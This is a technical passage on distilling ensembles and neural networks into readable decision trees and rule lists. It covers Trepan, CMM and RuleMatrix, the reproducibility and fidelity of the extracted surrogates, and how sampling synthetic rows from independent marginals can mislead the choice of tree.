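For the telephone task, the oracle was an ensemble of 20 neural networks. Each of the 2,686 rows used 23 features to describe a fault on a local line, which could have one of three diagnoses. The Addemup algorithm built the networks from the rules of an existing expert system, then altered their structure through a genetic search. An average ensemble had 942 units and 10,839 adjustable parameters.

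The extracted trees had fewer than ten internal nodes on average and classified 63.3% of test rows correctly, compared with 65.3% for the ensembles and 60.7% for C4.5. They kept a little over half of the ensembles' advantage over C4.5. Their fidelity was 89.3%, so they disagreed with the ensemble's diagnosis in about one case in nine. Larger trees did little better, which Craven attributes to the sampler, because it ignores strong dependences among the features.

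### Two samples, two trees

Because the synthetic rows are random, a second run of the same procedure on the same oracle can produce a different tree. In the heart-disease example above, the three conditions are equally informative on their own. If the surrogate uses only single-feature tests, chance decides whether it starts with age, ECG or cholesterol, and the tests further down change accordingly. All three trees can describe the oracle perfectly, but a doctor who sees one of them may conclude that its first test is the most important. (The m-of-n search doesn't have this problem here, since it arrives at the same two-of-three test from any of the three.)

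Craven measured fidelity, accuracy and size, but not whether the trees were reproducible. Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, proposed drawing rows at each node until a repeat run would probably choose the same test. They favor tests with a low Gini index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen rows from the same branch have different classes, averaged over the branches.

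Suppose the best test beats a rival by a difference *D* on *N* rows, and the variance of *D* is *s*²/*N*. In a new sample of the same size, the difference will again be around *D*, but with variance 2*s*²/*N*, because both samples are subject to chance. The probability that the rival wins next time is therefore

*p* = P(*Z* > *D*√*N* / (*s*√2))

where *Z* has a standard normal distribution. To bring this down to a chosen level α, the number of rows must be at least

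*N*′ = 2*s*²*z*<sub>α</sub>²/*D*² = *N*(*z*<sub>α</sub>/*z*<sub>*p*</sub>)²

where *z*<sub>α</sub> and *z*<sub>*p*</sub> are the values that *Z* exceeds with probability α and *p*. For example, if the rival has a 30% chance of winning with 1,000 rows, reducing that to 10% takes about 6,000 rows. If it has a 45% chance, about 104,000 rows are necessary. Halving *D* quadruples the requirement, and if two tests are exactly equal, no number of rows is enough.

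When there are several alternatives to the current best test, Zhou and Hooker add up the probabilities that each one is better, which gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them is. They also cap the number of rows per node and use the current best test when they reach the cap. Their sampler copies real rows and adds noise, so it keeps much of the dependence among features, but the calculation works with any sampler.

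One experiment applied the method to a questionnaire for severe depression, with 836 patients and 88 questions. For a single fixed forest, 100 trees were grown from different synthetic samples, with a cap of a million rows per node. All 100 trees had the same tests in the top two layers, and 92 had the same tests in the top four. With a fifth layer there were ten different trees, the most common of which appeared 68 times. The trees agreed with the forest on about 90% of cases. Raising the cap from 100,000 to a million rows made the trees more reproducible but did not noticeably change this agreement.

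In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) extended the experiment to eight data sets. For comparison, they grew trees from one fixed batch of synthetic rows, nine times the size of the training set. The table shows how many different trees each method produced in 100 runs, counting two trees as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched.

| Data set | Different trees, fixed batch | Different trees, adaptive | Runs with the commonest adaptive tree |
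|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

For the depression data, the fixed batch had 4,500 rows for the whole tree, whereas the adaptive method could use up to 500,000 at every node. Zhou and colleagues expected that a large enough fixed batch would work about as well. The results are therefore better evidence about the number of rows than about the adaptive rule, and they suggest that Trepan's 1,000 or 10,000 rows per node are often too few for a reproducible tree. The different trees agreed with the forest about equally often, so an analyst who checks only fidelity would not notice the poor reproducibility.

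*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) compares whole trees instead of single tests. Its method grows 100 candidate trees from separate synthetic samples and picks the one that best matches the oracle on a further sample. It then uses a similar formula to decide whether that sample is large enough for a repeat run to pick the same tree. With trees three tests deep, a random forest as the oracle and at most 100,000 rows, the share of runs producing the most common tree rose from 44% to 100% on mammography data and from 11% to 94% on breast-cancer data. This standard is looser than the one in the table because two trees count as the same if they use the same features in the same places, even if their thresholds differ.

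Under the same conditions, the 2018 method produced its most common breast-cancer tree in only 14% of runs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that choosing tests one after another lets errors build up. The lower cap on rows per node may also have contributed, since the 2018 paper allowed five times as many. The newer method brought no visible improvement for breast-cancer trees seven tests deep, because too many candidates matched the forest about equally well. Drawing each feature independently made the shallow trees more reproducible, though possibly by separating them on combinations of features that rarely occur in practice.

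All these experiments keep the oracle fixed. If the hospital trained its forest on another 300 patients, the forest would change and the surrogate might change with it, however many synthetic rows the analyst drew. The 2018 paper addresses one part of this problem, which is how deep the tree should go. It estimates how much a random forest's predictions would vary with the training sample, then tests whether the predictions within a leaf differ by more than that variation would explain. In a simulation where only one split was real, 497 of 500 trees made a first split and none made a second. In the depression data and in data on reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth before the test would have stopped them.

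Reproducibility is still not a standard criterion in comparisons of surrogates. Mairhöfer and colleagues (November 2026) judge methods by their similarity to the forest, complexity, accuracy and running time, but not by whether a second run gives the same result. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does measure reproducibility, for surrogates that explain a single prediction. It generates several random samples around the same row, produces an explanation from each, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of explanations. A score near 1 means the explanations hardly depend on the sample. Unlike a count of identical trees, this score distinguishes a small change from a complete one.

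### Grouping correlated features

Near-ties between tests are especially likely when features are correlated. If a data set contains unemployment rates for men, for women and for young people, a tree may pick any of them, and a slightly different sample may change the choice. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) modifies Trepan for such data. It sorts the features into groups, called concepts, and requires each m-of-n test to use features from only one group. A reader can then see that a test concerns, for example, the labour market, even if the choice of indicator within the group is partly arbitrary.

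An expert can define the groups, or they can be built automatically from the data. In the automatic version, a feature joins a group only if its absolute correlation with every member is at least 0.9. Renard and colleagues also hoped to make m-of-n tests easier to read, since a person can hardly keep all the combinations in mind. A five-of-ten test, for instance, can be passed with any of 252 combinations of five conditions.

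They tested both versions on a dataset of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, with a little over 700 rows. The task was to predict whether unemployment would fall, and the oracle was a random forest of 200 trees with 82% accuracy. The surrogates had at most ten nodes and used at least 100 rows per node. The table shows their fidelity in percent, with the standard deviation across five test sets.

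| Conditions per test | Trepan | Expert groups | Correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 ± 7 | 65 ± 9 | 71 ± 6 |
| Up to 3 | 72 ± 6 | 76 ± 4 | 75 ± 5 |
| Up to 5 | 71 ± 4 | 73 ± 2 | 71 ± 8 |

Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so grouping had no clear effect on fidelity. Plain Trepan did not benefit from longer tests either, which fits the suspicion that m-of-n tests suit networks better than forests, though one small data set is not enough to confirm it. Fidelity was low, at 65% to 76%, and even the best of these trees disagreed with the forest on about a quarter of the months. Renard and colleagues based their claim that the grouped trees are easier to interpret on the judgement of economic experts, and they did not test whether grouping makes the trees more reproducible.

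## Fitting a set of if-then rules instead of a tree

The last step of the procedure can use a rule-learning algorithm to fit if-then rules to the same labelled rows instead of a tree. Unlike rules read off a tree, these don't have to share a first test, and a patient may satisfy several of them or none.

This freedom can make the surrogate much shorter. Suppose the oracle predicts disease for patients over 60 with an abnormal ECG, and also for patients with high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Two rules and a default of "healthy" describe this completely. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs six tests and seven leaves, because it has to test cholesterol and blood pressure in two places, for patients aged 60 or under and for older patients with a normal ECG. If the oracle also predicted disease from a third pair of conditions on other features, one more rule would be enough,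 but the tree would need 14 tests in total.

Patients who satisfy no rule get a default class. If a patient satisfies rules with different classes, an ordered rule list uses the class of the first rule that applies. An unordered rule set needs another way to settle the conflict, such as a vote among the rules that apply.

The order of the rules in a list can change its predictions. If the first rule is "if under 45, then healthy" and the second is "if abnormal ECG, then disease", a 40-year-old with an abnormal ECG counts as healthy. Swapping the two rules makes the same patient count as diseased. Order also makes later rules harder to read. The eighth rule applies only to patients who match none of the first seven, so its full condition is much longer than its text.

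*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies with conflicting results about which format is easiest for readers. In one study, people interpreted rule sets faster and more accurately than ordered lists. In another, decision tables gave better results than trees or lists. In a third, structured if-then-else text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a particular action.

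### Two rules from six rows

The table shows six synthetic patients with the oracle's labels.

| Patient | ECG | Cholesterol | Age | Oracle's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abnormal | 210 | 48 | Disease |
| 2 | Abnormal | 290 | 66 | Disease |
| 3 | Normal | 265 | 71 | Disease |
| 4 | Normal | 280 | 44 | Healthy |
| 5 | Normal | 190 | 74 | Healthy |
| 6 | Normal | 230 | 52 | Healthy |

A simple rule learner looks for a condition that picks out only diseased patients. "Abnormal ECG" covers patients 1 and 2, so it becomes the first rule, and the learner sets those two rows aside. Among the other four, "cholesterol above 240" covers patients 3 and 4, who have different classes. Adding "age over 60" leaves only patient 3. The remaining patients are all healthy, which gives the default:

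1. If the ECG is abnormal, predict disease.
2. Otherwise, if cholesterol is above 240 and age is over 60, predict disease.
3. Otherwise, predict healthy.

Patient 2 satisfies both rules, which causes no conflict here because both predict the same class. A tree for the same six rows would have three tests and four leaves.

Setting rows aside after each rule causes the same shortage of data as splitting a tree, and synthetic rows help in the same way.

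### CMM: one rule set for a bagged ensemble

Pedro Domingos designed Combined Multiple Models (CMM) for ensembles, unlike Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, which was designed for single networks. In *Knowledge Discovery via Multiple Models* (1998), he used CMM with bagging and C4.5RULES, a program that turns unpruned C4.5 trees into rules (manual page *c4.5rules*). The program starts with one rule for each path through a tree, then drops conditions and whole rules that don't seem to help, so the remaining rules can overlap or leave gaps.

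CMM works as follows.

1. Draw several samples of the training rows with replacement, each as large as the training set. On average, a sample contains 63% of the original rows, some of them more than once.
2. Run C4.5RULES on each sample. The resulting rule sets form the ensemble.
3. Generate a large number of synthetic rows from the models in the ensemble.
4. Label each synthetic row with the ensemble's majority vote.
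5. Add the original training rows, with their true classes.
6. Run C4.5RULES once more on the combined rows, and keep the rule set it returns.

The sampler in step 3 doesn't use global marginals. In *CTC*, Gurrutxaga, Pérez and colleagues (2007), who reimplemented CMM with trees, say it draws an equal number of rows from the probability distribution implicit in each tree. They don't explain how a tree implies a distribution, but the natural reading is that the sampler picks a leaf with probability equal to its share of the training rows, then chooses feature values that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf.

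On this reading, CMM can preserve some of the dependence among features. In the earlier example, 140 of 300 patients both smoke and cough, 10 only smoke, 10 only cough and 140 do neither. If a tree tests both features on every path, its leaves hold 47%, 3%, 3% and 47% of the patients, and the synthetic rows are split in the same proportions. Sampling from the global marginals would put about 25% of the rows in each group.

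A tree that tests only smoking contains no information about how smoking and coughing are related. The sampler then has to draw the value for coughing from another source, which loses the dependence between the two. This is most likely for features that nearly duplicate each other. Once a tree has tested smoking, coughing may add so little information about the class that the tree never tests it. CMM's sampler may therefore miss some of the strongest dependences in the data.

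Dividing the synthetic rows equally also leaves few for each tree. Domingos generated 1,000 rows, or five per tree for an ensemble of 200. Gurrutxaga and colleagues thought this was too few for their larger data sets, so they used 1.5 times the number of training rows when that was more than 1,000. For their largest data set, this comes to about 6,700 rows, or 33 for each of 200 trees.

For some data, even writing a sampler is difficult. Van Assche and Blockeel (2007), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, worked with relational data, in which examples don't have a fixed list of features. Molecules, for instance, differ in how many atoms and bonds they have. An earlier method of Van Assche's built artificial examples by adding one constraint at a time and checking each against the others, but it needed the user to supply suitable background knowledge. The 2007 method takes its estimates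 from the ensemble's own trees instead of from artificial examples.

### How much of the ensemble's advantage CMM keeps

Domingos (1997), in *Why Does Bagging Work?*, applied the method to 26 data sets. Bagging made fewer errors than a single run of C4.5RULES on 22 of them, and the extracted rule set also beat the single run on 18 of those 22. On average, the rule set achieved 60% of bagging's reduction in errors. For example, if a single run misclassified 20% of patients and the ensemble 15%, a typical extracted rule set would misclassify about 17%.

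The extracted rule sets were also more complex than the single run's on all 26 data sets, usually by a factor of two to six. Domingos measured complexity by counting each condition and each rule's predicted class. If the single run produced ten rules with three conditions each, its complexity would be 40. The extracted set's would then be 80 to 240, equivalent to 20 to 60 rules of the same length. Even 60 such rules are far shorter than the ensemble, though still a lot to read.

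Domingos wrote the 1997 paper mainly to find out why bagging works. One can turn a bagged ensemble into a single, exactly equivalent tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. But that tree would have a leaf for every combination of leaves in the ensemble, and finding the smallest equivalent tree is probably intractable, so he used relearning from synthetic rows as an approximation. The relearned rules were always more complex than the directly learned ones, and he concluded that bagging works at least partly by correcting an excessive preference for simple models.

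If that is right, a small surrogate must lose some of the ensemble's advantage, however good the sampler is. But CMM's final run uses many more rows than the original run, and C4.5RULES can produce more conditions when it has more rows to support them. Some of the extra complexity may therefore come from the larger training set and not from the ensemble. One could test this by labeling the same synthetic rows with a single rule set and measuring how much the relearned rules grow.

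Domingos found that error and complexity tended to move in opposite directions when he varied the number of synthetic rows or the amount of pruning, so an analyst can use the number of rows to trade accuracy against length. In Trepan, whose trees have a fixed size limit, extra rows mainly make the choice of tests more reliable, but in CMM they also lengthen the explanation.

Gurrutxaga and colleagues got weaker results with trees. Across 11 data sets, the average error was 11.50% for a single C4.5 tree, 10.97% for CMM and 9.50% for bagging. CMM therefore kept only about a quarter of bagging's improvement. More than half of CMM's average gain came from one data set, on types of glass, where its error was 28.16% against 31.55% for C4.5. On six of the 11 data sets, CMM did slightly worse than C4.5.

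The comparison is somewhat unfair to CMM, because Gurrutxaga and colleagues chose the ensemble size that gave bagging its lowest error on each data set. They also used plain trees where Domingos used rules. Still, their results suggest that an analyst shouldn't count on keeping 60% of bagging's accuracy gain.

Their own method, Consolidated Trees, builds a single tree without any synthetic rows. At each node, it chooses a test from each bootstrap sample and uses the most common one. Its average error was 11.16%, not significantly different from CMM's, but its trees were smaller, with an average of 18 internal nodes compared with CMM's 30. They were also more stable, as two consolidated trees had 39% of their structure in common on average, compared with 25% for two CMM trees. The CMM trees came from different training rows as well as different synthetic rows, so the figures don't isolate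 the effect of the sampler. Domingos did find that CMM was more stable than a single run of C4.5RULES.

### Rules that predict well or rules that explain

None of these error rates measures CMM's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the ensemble. On the heart-disease data in Gurrutxaga and colleagues' test, bagging misclassified 20.39% of patients and CMM 22.85%. With those rates, CMM's fidelity could be anywhere from 57%, if the two never misclassified the same patient, to almost 98%, if CMM repeated all of the ensemble's mistakes.

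Zhi-Hua Zhou (not the Zhou who worked with Hooker on reproducible trees) calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma in *Rule Extraction* (2004). He distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is a means of getting good rules, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the aim is to understand the network. He argues that fidelity should not count towards the quality of the rules when extracting them *using* networks, and that accuracy should not count when extracting them *for* networks.

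CMM belongs to the first kind, since its fifth step keeps the true classes of the original rows. Wherever the ensemble is wrong about a training row, CMM therefore fits the rules to the true class instead of the ensemble's prediction. This makes sense for someone who wants accurate rules, but a hospital that wants to explain its ensemble should replace those classes with the ensemble's predictions, as Trepan does. If the ensemble is wrong about 15 of 273 training patients and CMM adds 1,000 synthetic ones, the replacement changes only about 1% of the rows, but those rows show where the ensemble goes wrong.

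For neural network ensembles, Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) developed REFNE, which uses the trained ensemble to generate instances and then extracts symbolic rules from them. Its purpose is to make the ensemble comprehensible, so fidelity is the appropriate test. *A Rule Learning Algorithm Based on Neural Network Ensemble* (Jiang, Chen and Zhou, 2003) uses much the same method for a different purpose. The ensemble prepares the training set for a rule learner, and the paper evaluates the rules by how well they generalise to new data.

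### RuleMatrix and Bayesian rule lists

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) is designed to explain models to people such as doctors, who know their own field but not machine learning. The method follows the four steps from the first section but uses a different sampler and a different readable model.

The sampler estimates a joint distribution:

*f*(*x*) = Pr(*x*<sub>cat</sub>) · *f*(*x*<sub>num</sub> | *x*<sub>cat</sub>)

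Here *x*<sub>cat</sub> stands for the categorical features and *x*<sub>num</sub> for the numerical ones. The first factor is the share of training rows with that combination of categories. The second is a kernel density estimate from those rows. In effect, the sampler copies a random real row, keeps its categories and adds noise to its numbers. The proportion of smokers who cough, for example, is therefore about the same in the synthetic data as in the training data.

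The noise is independent for each feature, which weakens correlations among the numerical ones. For a feature with standard deviation σ, its width is

σ × ((*c* + 2)*n*/4)<sup>−1/(*c*+4)</sup>

where *n* is the number of training rows and *c* the number of numerical features. With 273 patients and five numerical features, the width is about half of σ. This increases each feature's variance by about a quarter but leaves the covariances as they were, so a correlation of 0.8 between age and blood pressure falls to about 0.64. Independent sampling would reduce it to zero.

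The method has a different limitation with categorical data. It copies whole combinations of categories, so it never produces a new combination. If all the features are categorical, as in the voting data that Craven and Shavlik used, every synthetic row repeats a real row, and drawing more rows adds no information about the oracle.

To fit the rules, Ming and colleagues use Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues. It takes numerical features that have been divided into intervals, along with a set of candidate conditions that occur often enough in the sample. It searches for an ordered list of rules with a high posterior probability, which is proportional to the list's prior probability times the likelihood of the labels given the list. The user can set how strongly the prior favours short lists and short rules.

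For two classes, the usual likelihood is a product with one factor for each rule (including the default). If a rule covers *a* rows of one class and *b* of the other, its factor is

*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!

A rule that covers four rows of the same class contributes a factor of 1/5 to the likelihood, and one that covers two rows of each class contributes 1/30, so the likelihood is higher for rules that separate the classes.

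The formula also explains why more synthetic rows lead to longer lists. The prior stays the same however many rows the analyst draws, so its influence shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose an extra rule would split a mixed group into two halves, each with only one class. If the group has four rows, the rule makes the likelihood about three times as high, which a moderate preference for short lists can outweigh. If the group has 40 rows, the rule makes the likelihood about 13 billion times as high.

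Ming and colleagues observed this growth on three data sets when they varied the number of synthetic rows from a quarter of the training set to eight times its size. Fidelity generally rose with the number of rows, but the lists became much longer. They advise starting with as many synthetic rows as training rows, then adding more until fidelity is good enough or the list becomes too long, for example more than 60 rules.

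The next table gives the fidelity of the extracted lists in percent, averaged over ten runs. The oracles were a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes and neural networks with one, two or four hidden layers. The Adult data had twice as many synthetic rows as training rows, and the other datasets had four times as many.

| Data set | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Support vector machine |
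|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 |
| Adult | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |

On the bank-marketing data, fidelity was seven percentage points lower for the four-layer networks than for the one-layer networks. Most of the other differences between networks were small. None of the oracles was an ensemble, so the results don't show how well a rule list would describe a forest.

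Fitting the list takes much longer than sampling. Producing a list of 40 rules from 7,000 rows with 20 features took up to three minutes on a PC, of which estimating the distribution and drawing the rows took less than a second. An analyst who wants ten times as many rows will therefore wait mainly for the rule learner.

Because accurate lists can be long, Ming and colleagues display them as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per feature. A reader can look down the cholesterol column to find every rule that uses cholesterol, which is difficult in a written list. The display also shows each rule's fidelity on the data rows it covers. A list with 94% fidelity overall may still contain a rule that matches the oracle only half the time. Users can collapse rules that cover few data rows or separate the classes poorly, which lets them explore more than 100 rules. But collapsed rules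 still affect the ones below them, because a rule applies only when no earlier rule does.

Later systems changed how the rules are organised and displayed. Yuan and colleagues first fit a tree-based surrogate, then turn its paths into rules and arrange them in a hierarchy that shows which rules share conditions. Users set limits on each rule's fidelity, coverage and length. In a study with 24 volunteers, people new to the display read the rules with very few mistakes. *RuleExplorer* (2024) applies the matrix design to tree ensembles and adds a score for how much each rule deviates from the others. The score can help users notice unusual rules that a filter on coverage would hide.

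## What independent sampling keeps and what it loses

Let *P* be the joint distribution of the real rows, and let *Q* be the distribution of the rows that the plain sampler draws from global marginals. Since the sampler draws each feature independently, the probability of a row under *Q* is the product of the marginal probabilities of its values:

*Q*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*d*</sub>) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*d*</sub>)

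If the marginals are accurate, every statistic of a single feature, such as its mean, variance or percentiles, is the same under *P* and *Q*. So is the average of a sum of features. Suppose a risk score gives one point for smoking and one for a chronic cough. Half of the patients in the earlier example smoke and half have a cough, so the average score is 1 for both real and synthetic patients. But 47% of the real patients score 2, compared with 25% of the synthetic ones, so an oracle that predicts disease at a score of 2 would predict it about half as often for the synthetic patients.

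Independent sampling removes the correlations between features, apart from small ones that arise by chance in a finite sample, and creates combinations that never occur in reality. If half of a hospital's patients are women and 5% of all patients are pregnant, about 2.5% of the synthetic patients will be pregnant men. The problem can get much worse when a program replaces a categorical feature with one yes-or-no column per category, as many do. If the feature has four equally common categories and the sampler treats the columns as separate features, only about 42% of the synthetic rows will have exactly one "yes". The analyst can avoid this by sampling the original feature and creating the columns afterwards.

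Sklar's theorem separates what the sampler keeps from what it discards. As Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, explain, any joint distribution splits into its marginals and a copula, which describes how the features depend on one another. For continuous features, the joint density is

*p*(*x*) = *c*(*F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *F*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*d*</sub>)) × *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *f*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*d*</sub>)

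where *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the density of feature *j* alone, *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the share of patients at or below the value *x*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *c* is the density of the copula. Independent sampling keeps every *f*<sub>*j*</sub> and replaces *c* with 1. Faul and colleagues estimate *c* as well. They convert each value to its percentile, fit a copula to the percentiles, draw new percentiles from it and convert them back. Their purpose was to let researchers share medical records, such as those of 359 women in Bern, without exposing patients, but a surrogate could use the same sampler.

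### A limit on the change in fidelity

For a given surrogate and oracle, let *E* be the set of rows on which the two predict the same class. Fidelity is then *P*(*E*) on real rows and *Q*(*E*) on synthetic rows. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Since *E* is an event, the two fidelities can't differ by more than that distance.

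A second quantity, total correlation, measures how far the features are from independence:

*T* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

It is zero when the features are independent, and it equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the joint distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard facts collected in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), links *T* to total variation distance. Together, the two steps give

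|fidelity under *P* − fidelity under *Q*| ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(*T*/2)

For smoking and coughing, the event whose probability differs most is "both or neither", at 93% among real patients and 50% among synthetic ones. The total variation distance is therefore 0.43. The total correlation is 0.45 nats, which gives a slightly looser limit of 0.47.

The limit also applies to the choice between surrogates. Suppose one tree has the highest fidelity on synthetic rows and another tree of the same size has the highest fidelity on real rows. On real rows, the first tree's fidelity can be lower than the second's by at most twice the total variation distance, because each tree's fidelity can differ between synthetic and real rows by at most that distance. If the distance is 0.05, choosing the first tree lowers fidelity by at most ten percentage points.

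In practice the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. Pinsker's inequality gives no information once *T* reaches 2 nats, and ten jointly normal features exceed that if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 (*T* is then 2.27). The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e<sup>−*T*</sup>), is always below 1, but for these ten features it only limits the change in fidelity to 95 percentage points. *E* depends only on the features that the oracle or the surrogate uses, so dependence among the others doesn't affect fidelity and the analyst can leave them out of the calculation. However, an ensemble of hundreds of trees tends to use nearly every feature.

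### An example where the sampler picks the wrong tree

Suppose a data set has three yes-or-no features, *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> and *A*<sub>3</sub>, that record nearly the same thing, such as whether blood pressure is high at home, at the clinic and overnight. Each is 1 ("yes") for half of the patients. All three agree in 95% of real rows, and the other 5% is split evenly among the six remaining patterns. A fourth feature, *C*, is an independent coin flip. The oracle outputs *C* when the three agree and *A*<sub>1</sub> when they don't.

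An ensemble could plausibly behave this way. Only about 15 of the 300 training patients would have readings that disagree, so the training data do little to determine the ensemble's predictions for such patients.

The sampler draws the three readings independently, so they all agree in only two of the eight equally likely patterns, or 25% of rows. If the surrogate can use only one test, a tree that tests *C* matches the oracle whenever the readings agree and half the time otherwise, while a tree that tests *A*<sub>1</sub> matches it whenever they disagree and half the time otherwise.

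| | Real rows | Synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|
| All three readings agree | 95% | 25% |
| Fidelity of the tree on *C* | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Fidelity of the tree on *A*<sub>1</sub> | 52.5% | 87.5% |

A learner trained on the synthetic rows will choose *A*<sub>1</sub>, and the resulting surrogate will do barely better than guessing on real patients. The analyst would see 87.5% fidelity on the synthetic rows and have no reason to suspect the problem.

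The total variation distance is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Total correlation is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75), or about 1.13 nats, so Pinsker's limit is about 0.75. Each tree's fidelity shifts by 0.35, well within the limit, but the shifts go in opposite directions and reverse the ranking.

Trepan mixes real rows with synthetic ones, which helps only if there are enough real rows. It chooses the tree on *C* when real rows make up more than 36% of the mixture. With 300 real patients and a minimum of 1,000 rows at the root, the share is 30%, so Trepan would choose *A*<sub>1</sub>. Raising the minimum to 10,000 reduces the share to 3%. The synthetic rows do harm here, because the 300 real patients alone would have been more than enough to choose *C*.

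### What local marginals repair

If the sampler re-estimates the marginals at each node, the second layer of tests corrects most of the error. Among real patients with *A*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *A*<sub>2</sub> and *A*<sub>3</sub> are each 1 in 96.7% of cases. Drawing the two independently at those rates makes all three readings agree in 93.4% of the synthetic rows at that node, close to the true 95%. The total variation distance within the branch is 0.03, compared with 0.70 at the root. The same happens in the other branch. The oracle now outputs *C* for most of the synthetic rows, so the next test in both branches is *C*, and fidelity on real rows returns to 97.5%.

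With global marginals, a second layer would not change the tree's predictions. At the node with *A*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the oracle outputs 0 only if *A*<sub>2</sub> and *A*<sub>3</sub> are both 1 and *C* is 0, which is true of one in eight synthetic rows there. Zeros remain a minority in both branches whichever feature the learner splits on next, so the tree still predicts *A*<sub>1</sub> and its fidelity on real rows stays at 52.5%.

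The tree with local marginals is still a misleading explanation. It has three tests, *A*<sub>1</sub> at the root and *C* below it on each side, but it makes the same predictions as the single test on *C*. A doctor who reads it from the top would think that home blood pressure matters most to the ensemble, although changing that measurement never changes the tree's prediction. Trepan's final clean-up doesn't remove the root test, because it merges leaves only when they all predict the same class.

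The repair also worked only because the tree happened to split first on one of the dependent features.

### Why the size limit is responsible

A tree with seven tests can reproduce this oracle exactly. It tests *A*<sub>1</sub> at the root, then *A*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>3</sub> and *C* on each side. With enough rows from *Q*, a tree learner will find such a tree, and its fidelity will be 100% on real rows as well.

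This holds for any oracle that the surrogate can match exactly. Each value in a real row has a positive marginal probability, so *Q* gives every possible real row a positive probability too. If the surrogate and the oracle never disagree under *Q*, they never disagree under *P*. When the match is imperfect, let *M* be the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) for any row. Then

1 − fidelity under *P* ≤ *M* × (1 − fidelity under *Q*)

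In the example, *M* is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. The tree on *A*<sub>1</sub> disagrees with the oracle on 12.5% of synthetic rows, so by the inequality it can disagree on at most 3.8 × 12.5% = 47.5% of real rows, which is exactly its actual rate. A larger tree with 99% fidelity on synthetic rows would have at least 96.2% fidelity on real ones.

*M* can be enormous when many features move together. If twenty yes-or-no features always agree, and half of all real rows are "yes" on all of them, only about one synthetic row in a million will be. *M* is then over 500,000, and even 99.99% fidelity on synthetic rows doesn't guarantee any fidelity on real ones. A large tree is safe in principle, but the sampler may need to draw an impractical number of rows to produce enough that resemble ordinary patients for the tree to learn from.

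Statisticians call this problem covariate shift. The rows used for fitting and the rows of interest follow different distributions, but the same rule produces their labels. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal in large samples if the model can express the true relationship. If it can't, it is best to weight each row by the ratio of its density in the population of interest to its density in the sample. A small surrogate falls into the second case by design, because the hospital wants something simpler than the ensemble.

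Later work supports the same division. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that much of the research suggesting that weights are unnecessary assumes a model class containing the true function, which real models often don't satisfy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, when a model can express the truth, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Its error after *n* rows still depends on the sampler. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is proportional to

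Tr(*I*<sub>T</sub> *I*<sub>S</sub><sup>−1</sup>)/*n*

where *I*<sub>T</sub> and *I*<sub>S</sub> are matrices that measure how much a row from the target distribution and a row from the sample reveal about the model's parameters. If the sampler's rows reveal little about the parameters that matter for real patients, more of them are necessary. These theorems concern models with a fixed set of parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, so they apply to a greedily grown tree only by analogy.

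### Weighting the synthetic rows

Shimodaira's remedy for a small model weights each synthetic row by *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), so rows count for less if the sampler produces them too often and for more if it produces them too rarely. The weighted share of agreement equals the fidelity on real rows because *Q*(*x*)*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*).

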